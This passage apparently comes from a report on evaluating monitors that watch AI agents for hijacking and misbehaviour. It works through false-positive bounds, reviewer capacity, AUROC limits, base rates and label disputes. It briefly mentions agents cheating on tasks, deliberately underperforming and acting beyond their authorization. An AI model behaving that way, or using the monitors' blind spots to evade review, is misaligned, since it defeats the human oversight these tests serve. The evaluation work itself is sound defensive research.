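The benign examples in a test matter as much as the harmful ones. If they are all calendar entries and meeting summaries, almost any monitor will have a low false-positive rate. The support company's monitor also has to handle bulk exports, password resets and the security team's break-in exercises. In *ADR*, most of the false alarms at a real company came from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase.

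Abbasi and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. One of their detectors flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are more difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is:

| Benign sessions in the test | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% |

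The detector and the attacks are the same in all three rows, so a precision figure means little unless the evaluators describe the benign cases used to calculate it.

A test of monitors would be more informative if it kept the most suspicious-looking honest runs under their own label and reported the results with and without them. Kucukkurt and Elasky had a model grade their honest runs for suspicion and replaced the 12 that scored highest. In nine of these, the agent had read a sensitive database key and then used it or built it into its work, although no one had told it to do harm. They argue, fairly, that labelling such runs "benign" would penalise good monitors. But an operator's real agents will do this too, and somebody will have to deal with the alarms. The best monitor in the study raised 13 false alarms in 550 honest runs, or 2.4%. If it had flagged all 12 discarded runs and none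 of their replacements, the rate would have been 4.5%.

An operator can collect realistic hard cases from alarms that its analysts have cleared as false. But a test built from these cases is biased against the monitor that raised the alarms, because it got all of them wrong. A new monitor will look better on them even if it makes just as many mistakes on other cases.

### How many honest runs are enough?

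Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms in a test with n benign runs. Its true false-positive rate, p, could still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

```
(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)
```

If a monitor's false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms in n benign runs falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a monitor raises no false alarms in n benign runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n.

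One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 benign runs. They report a false-positive rate of at most 0.4% (about 3/825) rather than zero. An operator with a million sessions a day could therefore get up to 4,000 false alarms a day from this detector.

Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 benign runs with no false alarms. The monitor is likely to pass this test only if its true rate is well below 1 in 100,000. Its chance of passing is only 5% if the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and about 74% if the true rate is 1 in a million.

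The runs also have to be varied. If an agent produces 300,000 runs by repeating the same 116 tasks, those runs provide good evidence about those tasks but little about others. For this reason, Ahad and colleagues treat their study as 24 cases, although they made 96 test conditions from them.

Few researchers can produce 300,000 varied runs, but a large operator handles that many sessions in a morning. If harm is rare, nearly all of those sessions are benign, so the share that the monitor flags is an approximate upper limit on its false-positive rate. Staff have to read only the flagged sessions to see which alarms were false. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, so its false-positive rate at that level can't have been much above 0.005%. The detection rate can't be estimated this easily from ordinary traffic.

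Reading the flagged sessions matters because "benign" labels are often guesses. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains records of 10,919 agent runs, including some in which the agent cheats on its task or deliberately does badly. METR checked 1,014 of the benign runs by hand. It presumed that another 8,229 were benign and estimated that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would correctly flag about 500 of these unchecked runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR avoids this problem by reporting results only for the checked runs. But with 1,014 runs, even zero false positives could not show that a monitor's true rate is below about 0.3%.

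### A thousand reviews a day

Reviewers' time is limited, so a test should also measure how many harmful sessions reach a human reviewer. Suppose the operator with a million sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, has enough staff to review 1,000 and is choosing between two monitors. In this invented example, Monitor A detects 80% of harmful sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Monitor B detects 95% and has a false-positive rate of 2%.

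```
A flags:   10 × 0.80 + 999,990 × 0.001  ≈  1,008 sessions
B flags:   10 × 0.95 + 999,990 × 0.02   ≈ 20,009 sessions
```

The staff can read almost everything that A flags, but only a twentieth of what B flags. If they choose at random which of B's flags to read, they will see fewer than 5% of the harmful sessions.

They would do better to start with the sessions that B scores as most suspicious. How much better depends on the scores. If every harmful session that B flags outranks every false alarm, the staff will see all 95%. If B's scores are uninformative above its threshold, ranking won't help. For a case in between, suppose the scores of benign and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. B's two rates then imply that the curves' means are 3.7 standard deviations apart, and 73% of the harmful sessions will be in the top 1,000.

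| Monitor | Order of review | Harmful sessions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any | 79% |
| B | Random | 4.7% |
| B | Highest score first, bell curves | 73% |
| B | Highest score first, perfect ranking | 95% |

B's detection rate and false-positive rate are the same in the last three rows, so an operator can't choose which monitor to buy from these two numbers alone. It also needs to know how many reviews it can do each day and each monitor's detection rate at the threshold that limit allows, which here means a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. With 20,000 reviews a day, B would find 95% of the harmful sessions and A, at its current threshold, would still find 80%.

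If a monitor answers only yes or no, the staff can't rank cases by its answers. Evaluators with access to the model's probabilities can use them as scores instead. Abbasi and colleagues used the probability that the model would answer "true".

Kucukkurt and Elasky's results include a real counterpart to A and B. Kimi K3 caught 85.8% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of honest runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna caught 92.5% but flagged 31.5% of honest runs. At those rates, if staff reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen flags from a million sessions, they would see about 3.6% of the harmful sessions with Kimi K3 and 0.3% with Luna. Flynt found a similar contrast between models that tied on their final verdicts about insiders. Ranking could change the comparison between Kimi K3 and Luna too, but 550 honest runs are too few to measure a detection rate at 0.1% false positives, because they would produce only about half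 a false alarm on average.

### Is one summary score enough?

Many papers report the AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above benign ones. It is useful for comparing monitors before anyone has chosen a threshold, and it doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test. Arp and colleagues recommend it for comparisons. In *SHADE-Arena*, an earlier test of agents with hidden side tasks, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, which clearly left room for improvement.

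Most of the AUROC comes from false-positive rates too high for any operator to handle. A monitor could give its highest scores to 1,000 honest sessions, the next highest to the 10 harmful ones, and lower scores to everything else. Its AUROC would be 0.999, but staff who worked down from the top and had time for only 1,000 reviews would find none of the harmful sessions.

Arp and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the area only up to a false-positive rate that people can handle. *Control OSWorld* calculates it up to 3% and also reports the detection rate at false-positive rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. METR used a false-positive rate of 5% for its dataset, where the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad behaviour. These figures are much more useful than a full AUROC, though even 1% is ten times the rate the operator can handle with 1,000 reviews a day.

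The AUROC also can't show whether a threshold still works when conditions change. If every score rises by two points because the records are longer, the order of the cases stays the same and so does the AUROC, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might now flag everything. Yang and colleagues, who tested monitors on long records, chose a different main measure partly for this reason.

### Reporting over a range of base rates

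Test data can't supply the missing base rate for AI agents. METR, for example, warns that the share of bad behaviour in its dataset isn't a meaningful base rate, because the researchers went looking for it. An evaluator can still report precision for a range of assumed base rates and leave readers to choose. For the two invented monitors:

| Share of sessions that are harmful | Precision of A | Precision of B |
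|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.05% |

The monitors look almost equally good in a test with equal numbers of attacks and honest runs, as in the first row. When only 1 in 1,000 runs is an attack, nearly half of A's alarms are true, compared with fewer than 5% of B's.

Published tests tend to resemble the first row. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agent records. In test sets that included both benign cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. With one such model, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo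 runs and 17% of benign ones. About 97% of those flags were correct, because 85% of the runs were hijacked. If 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than 10% of flags would be correct.

### When people disagree about the answer

All these measures depend on someone knowing which cases are harmful. People often agree on this. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 contexts in Jing and colleagues' benchmark and were unanimous on 186. After discussing the other 14, they overturned the majority view in three. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents act dangerously on innocent requests, human reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time on average, and an AI judge agreed with the majority 90.0% of the time.

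The disagreements tend to occur in cases that are also hardest for monitors, those near the limit of what someone has permitted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that an AI judge may consider an agent's action authorized when a person reads the same permission more narrowly. A test with a label error of a few percent can still distinguish a good monitor from a terrible one, but that error makes a claimed false-positive rate of 0.1% meaningless unless someone has carefully checked the flagged cases.

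Dropping the disputed cases would go against the advice of Arp and colleagues, who recommend keeping uncertain cases in the test data. The monitor will meet such cases in use, and a test without them is too easy. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) shows how easily they can be lost. It used an AI judge to screen 1,000 generated cases, and the judge rejected 102 for not fitting their intended label. Some were presumably badly written, but others may have been the borderline cases that a monitor most needs to be tested on. The benchmark does separate out-of-scope, abusive and malicious requests, so a harmless request that an agent shouldn't handle doesn't have to count as an attack.

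*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a more careful procedure for real coding sessions. An AI model could label a session a "tough call", and a second model acted as a sceptic and checked the cases that the first had called severe. Evaluators can use a label like this to score the monitor twice, counting the disputed cases first as harmful and then as benign. The two scores can differ widely. In *ADR*, analysts judged 34% of alerts to be true and malicious, 17% correct but not malicious, and 49% false. Precision was therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether an alarm about the company's own security testers counts as a success.

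### Testing the people as well

A flag achieves nothing if the reviewer dismisses it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, looks at how AI companies test the monitors that review their own agents' work after the fact. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about this. Both insert artificial attacks and check whether the monitor flags them, but Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged attacks get through its later filters and reach a person.

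GovAI recommends publishing the share of agent activity that the company monitors, the share of artificial attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplied together, these give the detection rate of the whole system. For Monitor A, assuming that it covers every session:

```
flagged × reviewed × escalated = 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.83 ≈ 66%
```

The 83% is the share of cases that security staff judged correctly in the experiment with alarms from their own workplace. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, the same monitor would lead to action on about 11% of harmful sessions. Raising its detection rate from 80% to 95% would add about two percentage points. The operator would gain far more by giving reviewers better evidence or fewer cases.

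GovAI also asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. The calculations above leave out this delay, so a reviewer who identifies the Northfield theft the next morning counts as a success, even though Dana has had the file since 14:02 the previous day.
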